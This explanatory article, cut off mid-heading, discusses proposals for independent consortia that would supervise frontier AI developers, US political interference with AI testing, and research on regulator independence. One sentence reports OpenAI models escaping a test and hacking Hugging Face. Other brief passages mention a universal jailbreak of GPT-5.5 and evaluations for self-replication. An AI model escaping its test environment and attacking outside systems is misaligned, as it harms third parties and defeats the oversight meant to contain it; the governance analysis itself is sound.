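# Independent consortia for supervising AI developers under a government mandate

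## What an independent consortium is and what it would supervise

An independent consortium for AI is a body outside government that supervises the companies building the most advanced AI models. Its members are those companies, specialists who test AI models, scientists, and representatives of the public. Governments give the consortium its task and its power over companies through a legal or official act called a mandate, but they do not run it.

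Nobody has yet set up an independent consortium to supervise AI developers under a government mandate. Advocates want one mainly because politicians can bend a government agency, or an international organisation that governments control, to their own ends. The idea began in policy papers, but Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to check the safety of AI models, with input from the industry. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers.

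### Frontier developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and do thousands of other things without a separate design for each. Most people agree on which companies are the clearest examples of frontier developers, but it is harder to decide which others to include.

According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), California was the first state in the US to regulate AI developers directly, and its law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, like multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion of them. This threshold largely determines which companies the law covers, because the California Legislature's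 *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines an AI model so broadly (roughly, any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce an output) that the definition alone would include a spam filter.

In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes nearly the same figure for a national supervisory body. Thomas wrote in July that only a handful of models on the market reached it. Thomas concedes that the figure measures the scale of training, not capability, and wants a capability test to replace it eventually. Other proposals use the company's finances instead.

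The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, already defines frontier models by capability. Its *Our mission* describes a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. This threshold rises as models improve, so nobody has to keep amending a number.

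Both methods can miss dangerous models. A count of operations misses a model that reaches dangerous abilities with less computation. A comparison with rivals lets a model drop out of scope once newer ones overtake it, even though it is no safer than before. To address the second problem, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing "fringe" systems, the models just behind the frontier, as strictly as frontier models, but without the continuous search for unknown dangers that a new frontier model needs.

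It also matters who draws the line, because the line determines which companies bear the costs of supervision and, in a body where companies vote, which of them vote on the rules. Established developers would gain from drawing it to suit themselves, so Thomas has a government agency draw it.

### What supervision consists of

Supervision is at least five jobs, and a body can do some of them without the others.

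Setting standards means writing down which dangers a developer must test for, how to test for them, and what result is good enough. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also propose standards for how evaluators report their findings. They thought these might be the most urgent, because Anthropic, a leading developer, had described difficulties working with outside evaluators.

Testing applies those standards to a model. Evaluators give it questions and tasks to find out whether it can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or spread copies of itself. Some of this testing is red teaming, in which experts attack the model to draw out behaviour its developer did not foresee.

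Thomas would have auditors examine the company itself, specifically how it selects data, trains its models and monitors them after release. Auditing and testing catch different failures, because a model can pass every test while its developer does a poor job of monitoring how customers use it.

A consortium could also have the power to permit or block models. Most people picture it using this power before a model's release, but it could do so at other stages. Under Gruetzemacher and colleagues' proposal, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model, and each evaluator would finish by recommending approval or rejection. Thomas would also require approval for models that a company uses only internally, which a rule about public release would miss.

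The last job is punishing breaches, and Thomas calls enforcement the least developed part of the American proposals. Thomas suggests that the private body could order extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, while a government agency would concentrate on suspensions and substantial fines.

These jobs require very different amounts of power. Anyone with the expertise can publish a standard. Testing requires access to the model, which a company may grant voluntarily. Blocking a release or collecting a fine over a company's objections requires legal authority. A body without a mandate can therefore seem useful for years, but a developer can still ignore a finding that would cost it a lot of money.

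### Three tests

Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "consortium" for any group of organisations, of the same or different kinds, that join forces for a purpose none could easily achieve alone. That definition is broad enough to include a few banks sharing a computer system, but three tests narrow it down.

- **Control of the board.** Neither a government nor the supervised companies can appoint or dismiss a majority of the people who head the body.
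- **Source of power.** The body's authority over companies comes from a mandate, so that a developer cannot escape it by resigning.
- **Membership.** The members are of several kinds, and the supervised companies are only one of them.

| Type of body | Who controls the board | Where its power comes from | Who its members are | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministry | A minister | Statute | None | US Department of Commerce |
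| Independent agency | Commissioners whom politicians appoint, usually for fixed terms | Statute | None | US Securities and Exchange Commission |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Governors from the industry and the public, under a supervising agency | Statute, plus the agency's approval of its rules | The companies it regulates | FINRA |
| Voluntary industry forum | Member companies | Members' consent | Companies | Frontier Model Forum |
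| Standards body | Its members | Other people's decision to adopt its standards | Mostly companies and technical organisations | World Wide Web Consortium |
| Intergovernmental organisation | Member states | Treaty | States | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Independent consortium | A majority that answers to neither government nor the supervised companies | Mandate | Developers, evaluators, scientists, public representatives | None yet in AI |

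The tests on control and on power are in tension, because a government that grants a mandate will usually want some say in how it is used. In the US the government must have a say, since constitutional law, as Thomas explains, stops a private body's rules from taking effect until a government agency approves them. So "outside government" has to mean that officials may review the board's decisions but may not fill the board with their own people. The distinction can be fine. In Thomas's design, the agency could veto a candidate for the board but could not nominate anyone or dismiss a sitting member.

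Self-regulatory organizations (SROs) are the bodies most like an independent consortium, and some are very similar. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and its rules bind its members with the force of law, but those members are all brokerage firms. Similarly, only developers would belong to Thomas's proposed SRO for AI, but governors with no material business tie to those developers would outnumber the industry's governors by two or three.

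That design fails the membership test on a strict reading, though such a reading seems too strict. Mixed membership is meant to stop any one group from deciding alone, and a board with an independent majority does much to prevent that. But such a board does not give evaluators and scientists a formal place in the body's daily work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, doubted that developers should have the same rights as other members. They suggested that a member with a conflict of interest might belong to the consortium without taking part in its decisions.

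### Hard cases

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium had the right name and an impressively mixed membership. The Department of Commerce launched it in February 2024 with more than 200 participants, according to Boston Global Forum's *US creates advisory group to consider AI regulation* (2024). They included Apple, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also Carnegie Mellon University, the Free Software Foundation and the payments company Visa. The NIST membership list has Anthropic on it, the evaluator Apollo Research, the civil society group Black in AI, and a seed company, Beck's Superior Hybrids. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the consortium.)

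The consortium was an advisory group with no power over anyone. It helped develop guidelines for red teaming, evaluation, risk management and watermarking AI-generated content. Organisations joined by signing a cooperative research agreement with NIST, which expected them to contribute expertise.

The members did not control the consortium either. On 29 May 2026 NIST announced that it had renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and would focus it on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. Some of the older safety work survived, and NIST restarted a task group on chemical and biological security. Although more than 280 organisations had joined by then, NIST chose the new purpose and required existing members to sign an amendment accepting it.

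The Frontier Model Forum is not independent of AI developers, because representatives of its member firms make up its operating board and the firms' fees fund it. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company that wants to join to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so universities and public-interest groups cannot join as members. The Forum chose its own three "core mandates", which are identifying best practices, advancing the science of AI safety, and helping companies, governments and researchers to share information. No government act backs these mandates, and none of them includes inspecting a member or stopping a release.

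*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a treaty that would make MAGIC the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most work.) Member states would order cloud-computing companies to refuse any training run above a set size and would control the supply of specialised chips. Because states would create and support MAGIC, it would be an intergovernmental organisation, even though it is called a consortium.

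MAGIC is also a poor candidate for an independent consortium because it would build advanced AI itself, making the supervisor and the developer the same institution. Hausenloy and colleagues relied on MAGIC to restrain itself. It would first build provably safe models that match existing abilities, then expand those abilities slowly, and it would stop building if it could not prove the models safe. They allowed that a separate auditing mechanism might complement MAGIC. That auditor would be a better candidate, but they likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is controlled by states.

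A newer plan is harder to classify. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By late September, the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for how developers test models before release, how they report safety incidents and how outside auditors earn certification. However, Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

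The companies took FINRA as their model, but FINRA's rules are binding because a statute and a government agency back them, and this plan has neither. The Standards Authority would therefore be a voluntary industry forum with an unusually ambitious programme. Such a forum could later acquire a mandate. In the route Thomas describes, developers would first form a voluntary body, the US government would then make compliance with its approved standards a condition of federal contracts, and Congress would pass a statute later. It is not obvious at which of these steps the body would acquire its mandate.

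### How the idea developed

An early proposal for private supervision of AI, Clark and Hadfield's preprint *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), called for governments to license competing private regulators and oversee their results. A later version, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gave two reasons. Legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal demands into technical ones quickly enough, and leaving the standards to industry takes decisions about values away from people who answer to voters. Private regulators would work faster and supply the technology, while elected governments would still choose the goals. The argument did not originally rest on a fear of political interference.

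In 2023, when GPT-4 was a leading model and there were few outside evaluators, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed a single international consortium to coordinate evaluations, set standards quickly and advise regulators. They were mainly concerned that evaluation was disorganized. Evaluators duplicated some work and neglected other risks, and a developer free to choose its own evaluator might pick a lenient one. They saw governments mainly as partners, but warned that a consortium dependent on government funding might be pressured into decisions it opposed by the threat of cuts. They left open whether the consortium should form inside or outside a government.

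In 2026, the proposals began to include a government mandate. Thomas suggested a federally supervised self-regulatory organization in April, Google published a plan with the same structure in June, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's version reached the White House chief of staff for review in July. That month, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a body. Instead, after a meeting between President Trump and company leaders at the end of September, six companies signed safety commitments built around independent audits and internal controls, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would stick to self-regulation.

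Thomas still cites the industry's expertise and speed, but adds an argument about American law. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas argues that it no longer makes sense to choose an agency for its formal independence. Thomas's plan would instead make the private body's board independent by letting only the board remove its members.

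## What counts as political interference, and what has happened in AI oversight

Political interference is the use of government power over a supervisor to change its technical findings or decisions for reasons outside its lawful task. Suppose a law requires a supervisor to test whether new AI models can help people break into computer systems. If the legislature amends the law to add tests for help with chemical weapons, it is giving political direction, which is an elected government's job. If a minister makes the supervisor drop a bad result because the developer is an ally, the minister is interfering.

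Political interference is hard to identify because it depends on the government's reasons. A government may dismiss a director for incompetence or for having once worked at a company it dislikes, and the dismissal letter could be the same in both cases. Outsiders rarely learn the true reason, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. The evidence favors a government that acted publicly, treated every company alike and gave a reason connected to the supervisor's task. It can mislead in both directions, because some security matters have to stay secret and an official with a bad motive can usually find a respectable excuse.

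Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is a fair example of direction rather than interference. Its main instruction, according to Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, was for national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities, then design a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for review. The order had critics on the left and the right, but Trump issued it openly and it named no company.

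Officials who want to interfere have at least five channels:

- Appointment and dismissal. Officials can choose a head who will reach the conclusions they want, or dismiss one who does not. One dismissal may be enough, because the next head will know about it.
- Budget. They can cut the supervisor's money, or hint that they might.
- Suppressed or altered findings. They can delay a report, keep it secret or have somebody rewrite it.
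- Selective enforcement. They can apply a rule strictly to a company they dislike and leave its rivals alone.
- Informal bargaining. They can settle privately with a company what a supervisor should have decided under published rules.

Officials can enforce rules selectively or bargain informally with companies directly, without a separate supervisor. On a strict reading this is not interference, because there is no supervisor whose judgement they could influence. It still matters because advocates of a consortium want to put a body between politicians and companies in those dealings.

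### The testing centre at the Commerce Department

The US government's main unit for testing AI models is a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first renaming as part of a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. Governments are entitled to change their priorities in this way, and this one did so openly.

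Hatheway (2026) notes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and presents itself as the industry's main contact in government. Because these agreements are voluntary, interfering with the centre would mostly change what officials and the public know about a model. The interference would affect a release only if somebody with more power acted on the centre's findings.

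#### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre. Burns was out of the job within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that this happened after the White House realised Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the administration. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people saw hostility to Anthropic as the motive.

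The department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department had simply picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and that an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. A developer's former employee arguably shouldn't run the office that tests its models, and that argument is a good one, but the department presumably knew where Burns had worked when it made the offer, so it is hard to believe that it discovered a conflict of interest late. The removal is certain and a political motive is plausible, but the public evidence for that motive consists of press reports and inference.

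Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after about three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that NIST director Arvind Raman would run the centre temporarily and that the Commerce Department expected to name a new head within weeks. The centre still had no permanent head in November. Fall's departure is not evidence of interference, but the vacancy leaves the centre without a leader of its own who could resist pressure.

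#### Fewer published findings

In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to anonymous sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd then asked two White House officials to let publication resume, according to his office's 30 June press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

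In November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This slightly overstates the change, since the centre's news list at NIST includes guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August. The centre still published some work on Chinese models, but House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026) cites reporting that the latest assessments no longer covered how the models manipulate content, a category that includes propaganda and censorship.

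Because the order called for a classified benchmark, officials may have needed the pause to decide which results to classify. This innocent explanation was reasonable in June, but it became weaker after the administration finished the framework at the start of August, because the pause was supposed to last only while officials put the order into effect.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. CAISI had announced the agreements that same month. The department gave no explanation, so it is unclear whether the removal was political interference or just poor coordination.

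#### Money and closeness to the White House

The centre has $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A budget this small limits what the centre can do, but underfunding counts as interference only if officials use money to influence a result. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

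The centre's position within the government has also changed. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the same two men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal, speaking anonymously to protect current staff.

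A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI. This could be true, and the Associated Press also quotes the view that being closer to the president might bring the centre prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it lacks. Transformer complained that American testing has little influence on what happens to a model, and access to the White House is one remedy for that.

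The critics in the Associated Press story worry that officials could now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though they do not say that this has happened. If it did, it would be both political interference and capture.

The arrangement's informality makes some difference. A president may openly reorganise the government's work on AI, as Trump did in October when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate it. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, points out that the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had no visible part in the plan. People can criticise that choice because they can see it. When staff answer formally to one office and informally to another, outsiders cannot tell who decided to withhold a report.

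Government control does not always stop a testing body from publishing its findings. The AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, mentions that the institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request) and published the result. The finding embarrassed an American company, so the case is only weak evidence that the institute is independent of British ministers.

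### Export controls and limited releases

By June 2026 Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. The company had tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of its Claude models, and since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at hacking that the company at first offered it only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

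On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, against two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*, the department ordered the company to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. Two weeks later the department let it supply Mythos 5 to a few approved organisations, and on 1 July both models returned.

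The administration's stated reasons fit the ordinary purpose of export controls. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the administration was concerned about the models' offensive cyber capabilities. The White House also said that Anthropic had made Mythos available to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials had threatened the company with controls a couple of weeks before imposing them.

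Critics suspected another motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* expressed doubt that the model had seriously frightened officials and described the order as part of the feud. Axios's sources described clashing personalities and a company that did not know how to talk to this administration. Both accounts are compatible with a real security concern, which could have turned into a shutdown because the two sides no longer trusted each other.

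In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) asked whether the government had singled out Anthropic or would treat the whole industry this way, which is the question that bears most on selective enforcement. An answer came within two weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with the government and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

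OpenAI's case makes it less likely that the policy was only a way to punish Anthropic, but does not rule it out, because Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request. That difference could reflect favouritism, or it could reflect timing, since Fable 5 was already on the market and GPT-5.6 was not. According to CyberScoop, five Democratic senators complained that the administration was inconsistent, being too aggressive towards Anthropic in June and too passive in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the company Hugging Face.

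The OpenAI episode is the clearest example of informal bargaining. Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing* reports that OpenAI openly said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. The government had just taken a competitor's best models off the market. It is hard to call a request voluntary under those conditions, even if the officials who made it had only security in mind.

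The June order explicitly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, yet within weeks the government was influencing when companies could release models and who could use them first. Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner had already made the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that leans towards the Democrats. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

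Conner also conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But the strongest objection to the June events does not depend on anyone's motive. Under an ordinary licensing law, the government publishes its criteria, gives reasons for a refusal and has to defend them in court if the company appeals. Here, when officials delayed a release, the company could not easily tell whether it had failed a test or lost a political argument. Axios' *AI+ Government* called this approach a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

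Companies may not always object to political interference. An article in Just Security argued in June that industry often agrees to voluntary regulation out of self-interest, and that the order could give more power to the White House and the industry together. A developer on good terms with officials might prefer a private understanding to a published rule that also protects its competitors.

### The unpublished framework

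The administration said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies took part and what legal authority the government had for it, and that it feared officials would favour some companies over others. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed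 the framework only "very partly".

The disclosures then stopped. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October, which withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. One was the seven-page framework itself, for which the government claimed exemptions covering classified information, information protected by other statutes, and internal deliberations.

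The government has a good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. But Protect Democracy had also asked for the list of "trusted partners" that could use models early and for the scheme's legal basis, and it is harder to see how publishing the legal basis would help attackers. Secrecy hides the evidence that would show whether officials had applied the same standard to every company, though it is not interference in itself.

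On September 14, while the lawsuit was under way, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis, a law professor, quoted the post and took it as a warning about any federal AI regulator, since the Supreme Court had decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss the heads of nearly all agencies.

This post should not count as interference, because a post doesn't change any test result. Trump's other statements do not suggest a plan to control every decision about AI either. Later that month, he asked developers for "tremendous self-policing". But if the president's judgement is the only safeguard, a supervisor has no authority to reach a conclusion he dislikes.

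### Other governments

Most of this record concerns the Trump administration, so the problem may be Trump rather than government control. There is less evidence from elsewhere.

Under Biden, leading developers also made voluntary agreements with the government to share details of their models with the new centre and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) says Trump's plan for early review was more or less the one Biden's administration had worked out in 2023. Conner, by contrast, describes Biden's requirements as small compared with what Trump's administration has assembled. Either way, a Democratic government also relied on agreements with companies that knew it could regulate them. But no case has come to light in which Biden's officials used those agreements for a purpose outside the centre's task, or removed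 its head for political reasons. The centre existed for little more than a year under Biden, so there was not much time for a conflict to develop.

China is a more extreme case. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, points out that the Chinese government can veto which AI products its citizens use and what content those products may produce. Under the definition used here, most of this overt political control is direction rather than interference, because Chinese law makes censorship part of the regulators' task.

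Political interference means diverting a supervisor from its lawful task. Censorship written into the supervisor's mandate therefore doesn't count. That result is uncomfortable, but the definition should not be broadened to avoid it, because a bad law is a different problem. An independent consortium might protect technical findings from a minister's private wishes, but it would offer much less protection against censorship required by its mandate.

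### Which channels governments have used

Informal bargaining is the best documented channel, because OpenAI itself said it had limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials have also removed a director and held back findings. Both acts are better established than their motives, and the evidence of a political motive is stronger for the removal of Burns than for the withheld findings. Selective enforcement is still an allegation. The government did act against Anthropic, but the company's models raised real security concerns, and OpenAI faced restrictions soon afterwards.

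No one has shown that officials have used budgets to interfere with AI oversight, or that they have altered findings as opposed to suppressing them. The most serious abuses that critics describe are also hypothetical. Conner imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. Conner also fears secret demands about what a model may say as a condition of release, and the James Madison Institute similarly worries that officials could use pre-release review to extract concessions. Because the framework is secret, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if any of this happened.

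## The argument for independence, premise by premise

Advocates of an independent consortium rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most of it fits five steps:

1. Decisions about the safety of AI models should follow technical merit and stay stable across elections.
2. People whom politicians can dismiss tend to bend to politicians.
3. Politicians can dismiss the heads of government agencies.
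4. Politicians cannot dismiss the board of a private body.
5. So the task of supervising AI developers belongs with a private body.

The first premise is a value judgement, and the next three are factual claims. The conclusion follows only with the further premise that a private body would not have faults as bad as the ones it avoids.

### Technical merit and stability

An election does not change whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Stable rules also have practical value because developers plan training runs and hire safety staff years ahead. A company that expects the rules to disappear under the next president has a reason to wait instead of complying.

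Safety decisions require value judgments as well as technical ones. Blocking a model may prevent an attack, but it also denies people the model's benefits, and testing cannot determine how much risk is worth accepting for how much benefit. Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that policymaking almost always involves tradeoffs between competing values, even when technical experts do it. If voters elect a government that promised faster releases, it is not obvious why a board of experts should stop it.

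The best reply is to divide the decision, so that elected politicians choose how much risk is acceptable and the supervisor measures whether a model exceeds that level. The supervisor would still make some judgments about how cautious to be, such as how skilled an attacker to simulate or what to do with an ambiguous result. But it would have far less discretion than if it had a general power to decide what is safe.

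The case for stability is also too broad, because AI changes so quickly that a rule that survives two elections may be obsolete. Independence should protect the procedure for changing rules rather than the rules themselves, so that a government that wants a looser threshold has to change it openly and for every company.

### Credible commitment

Political scientists have a theory, drawn from economics, of why a government would want a supervisor it cannot control. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can get worse results if it stays free to choose the best policy at each moment.

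The standard example is inflation. Suppose a government's loss is L = ½p² − b(p − e), where p is inflation, e is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is how much the government values the temporary boost to employment from surprise inflation. Once wages are agreed, e is fixed, and the government minimises its loss by setting p = b. But people can work this out in advance, so they expect b. Inflation of b then surprises no one, so employment gets no boost and the government's loss is ½b². The government would have lost nothing if it had promised zero inflation, been believed, and kept its promise. But people have no reason to believe the promise, because the government would gain by breaking it once wages were agreed. One solution is to give the decision to someone who does not share this temptation.

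Majone's *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001) applies this reasoning to regulation and distinguishes two reasons for delegating a task. If a government only wants expertise or saved effort, it should choose a delegate who shares its goals, and keep control. But if it wants people to believe its promises, it needs a delegate more like a trustee, because one it could overrule at any time would add nothing to its credibility.

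A similar problem could arise in AI. Suppose a government announces that it will hold back any model that fails a certain test. Two years later, a model from the country's leading developer fails while a foreign competitor is close behind, and the government is tempted to allow its release anyway. Developers who foresee this will spend less on passing the test. A supervisor that the government could not overrule would make the threat believable.

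This argument assumes that the government wants strict supervision and fears only that it will later fail to maintain it. An administration that prefers light supervision has no reason to commit itself this way, and later administrations may resent a commitment they did not make.

### Evidence that dismissal brings obedience

Most of the statistical evidence comes from central banks, because economists can compare their legal independence with inflation, which every country measures. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) scored the independence of central banks in 16 rich countries by averaging two existing indices, and compared the scores with inflation from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the top score of 4 and averaged about 3% inflation a year. New Zealand and Spain, with scores of 1 and 1.5, averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence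 had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm the rest of the economy.

Sixteen countries are too few to show what caused what. Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation produces both an independent central bank and low inflation. He found that independence had no effect of its own on inflation after accounting for that opposition.

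*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), the study that bears most directly on dismissal, covered 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the head of the bank changed was a better predictor of inflation. High inflation may also lead governments to dismiss central bankers, so the causation could run partly in that direction.

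Later research has mostly upheld the effect but found that it depends on a country's political institutions. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* (Klomp and de Haan, 2010) pooled 59 studies and still found an effect after correcting for journals' tendency to publish significant results. *More Effective than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) examined 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that legal independence went with lower inflation, especially in the more democratic countries. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that reforms reduced inflation most where other institutions placed moderate limits on the country's leaders. Leaders under weak limits could ignore the new law, while countries with strong limits had less of a problem to fix.

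Politicians can also get their way without dismissing anyone. Drechsel (2024), in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed*, used archives to count personal contacts between presidents and officials of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from 1933 to 2016. Drechsel separated pressure from ordinary conversation by using President Nixon's campaign to make the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, lower interest rates. Nixon applied this pressure even though the law protected Burns from being removed from the board over policy. Drechsel estimated that six months of pressure at half Nixon's level raises prices by several percent without increasing real economic activity.

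#### Regulators in law and in practice

Researchers distinguish a regulator's formal independence, the autonomy it has in law, from its actual independence, how freely it decides in practice. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Gilardi scored agencies in 17 western European countries and seven sectors on legal facts such as the length of the head's term, the grounds for dismissal and who controls the budget. Regulators of electricity and telecommunications tended to score higher than those for food safety or the environment. That fits the theory of credible commitment, because governments needed to reassure investors in newly opened markets. The pattern is less encouraging for AI, because supervising dangerous models has more in common with regulating food safety.

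The evidence on whether formal independence produces actual independence is mixed. Maggetti's *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007) compared a small sample of western European regulators and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age and its membership of a European network of regulators also mattered. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013) measured actual independence by the turnover of agency heads and found that stronger legal protection was associated with more of it. Turnover is an imperfect measure, because a government has no need to dismiss a head who already obeys.

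Politicians may also respond to legal protections for regulators by choosing appointees more carefully. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) studied more than 700 senior appointments to about 100 agencies in 16 western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency was formally more independent.

An American example is consistent with Maggetti's result. Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, never had explicit statutory protection against dismissals but for decades generally operated as if it did.

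Overall, the power to dismiss officials probably gives politicians more influence over their decisions, but removing that power eliminates only part of that influence. None of these studies covers AI evaluators, who may be more vulnerable to political pressure. The public sees inflation figures every month, but it may never learn that an official softened a finding about a model's hacking ability.

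### The president's power over agencies

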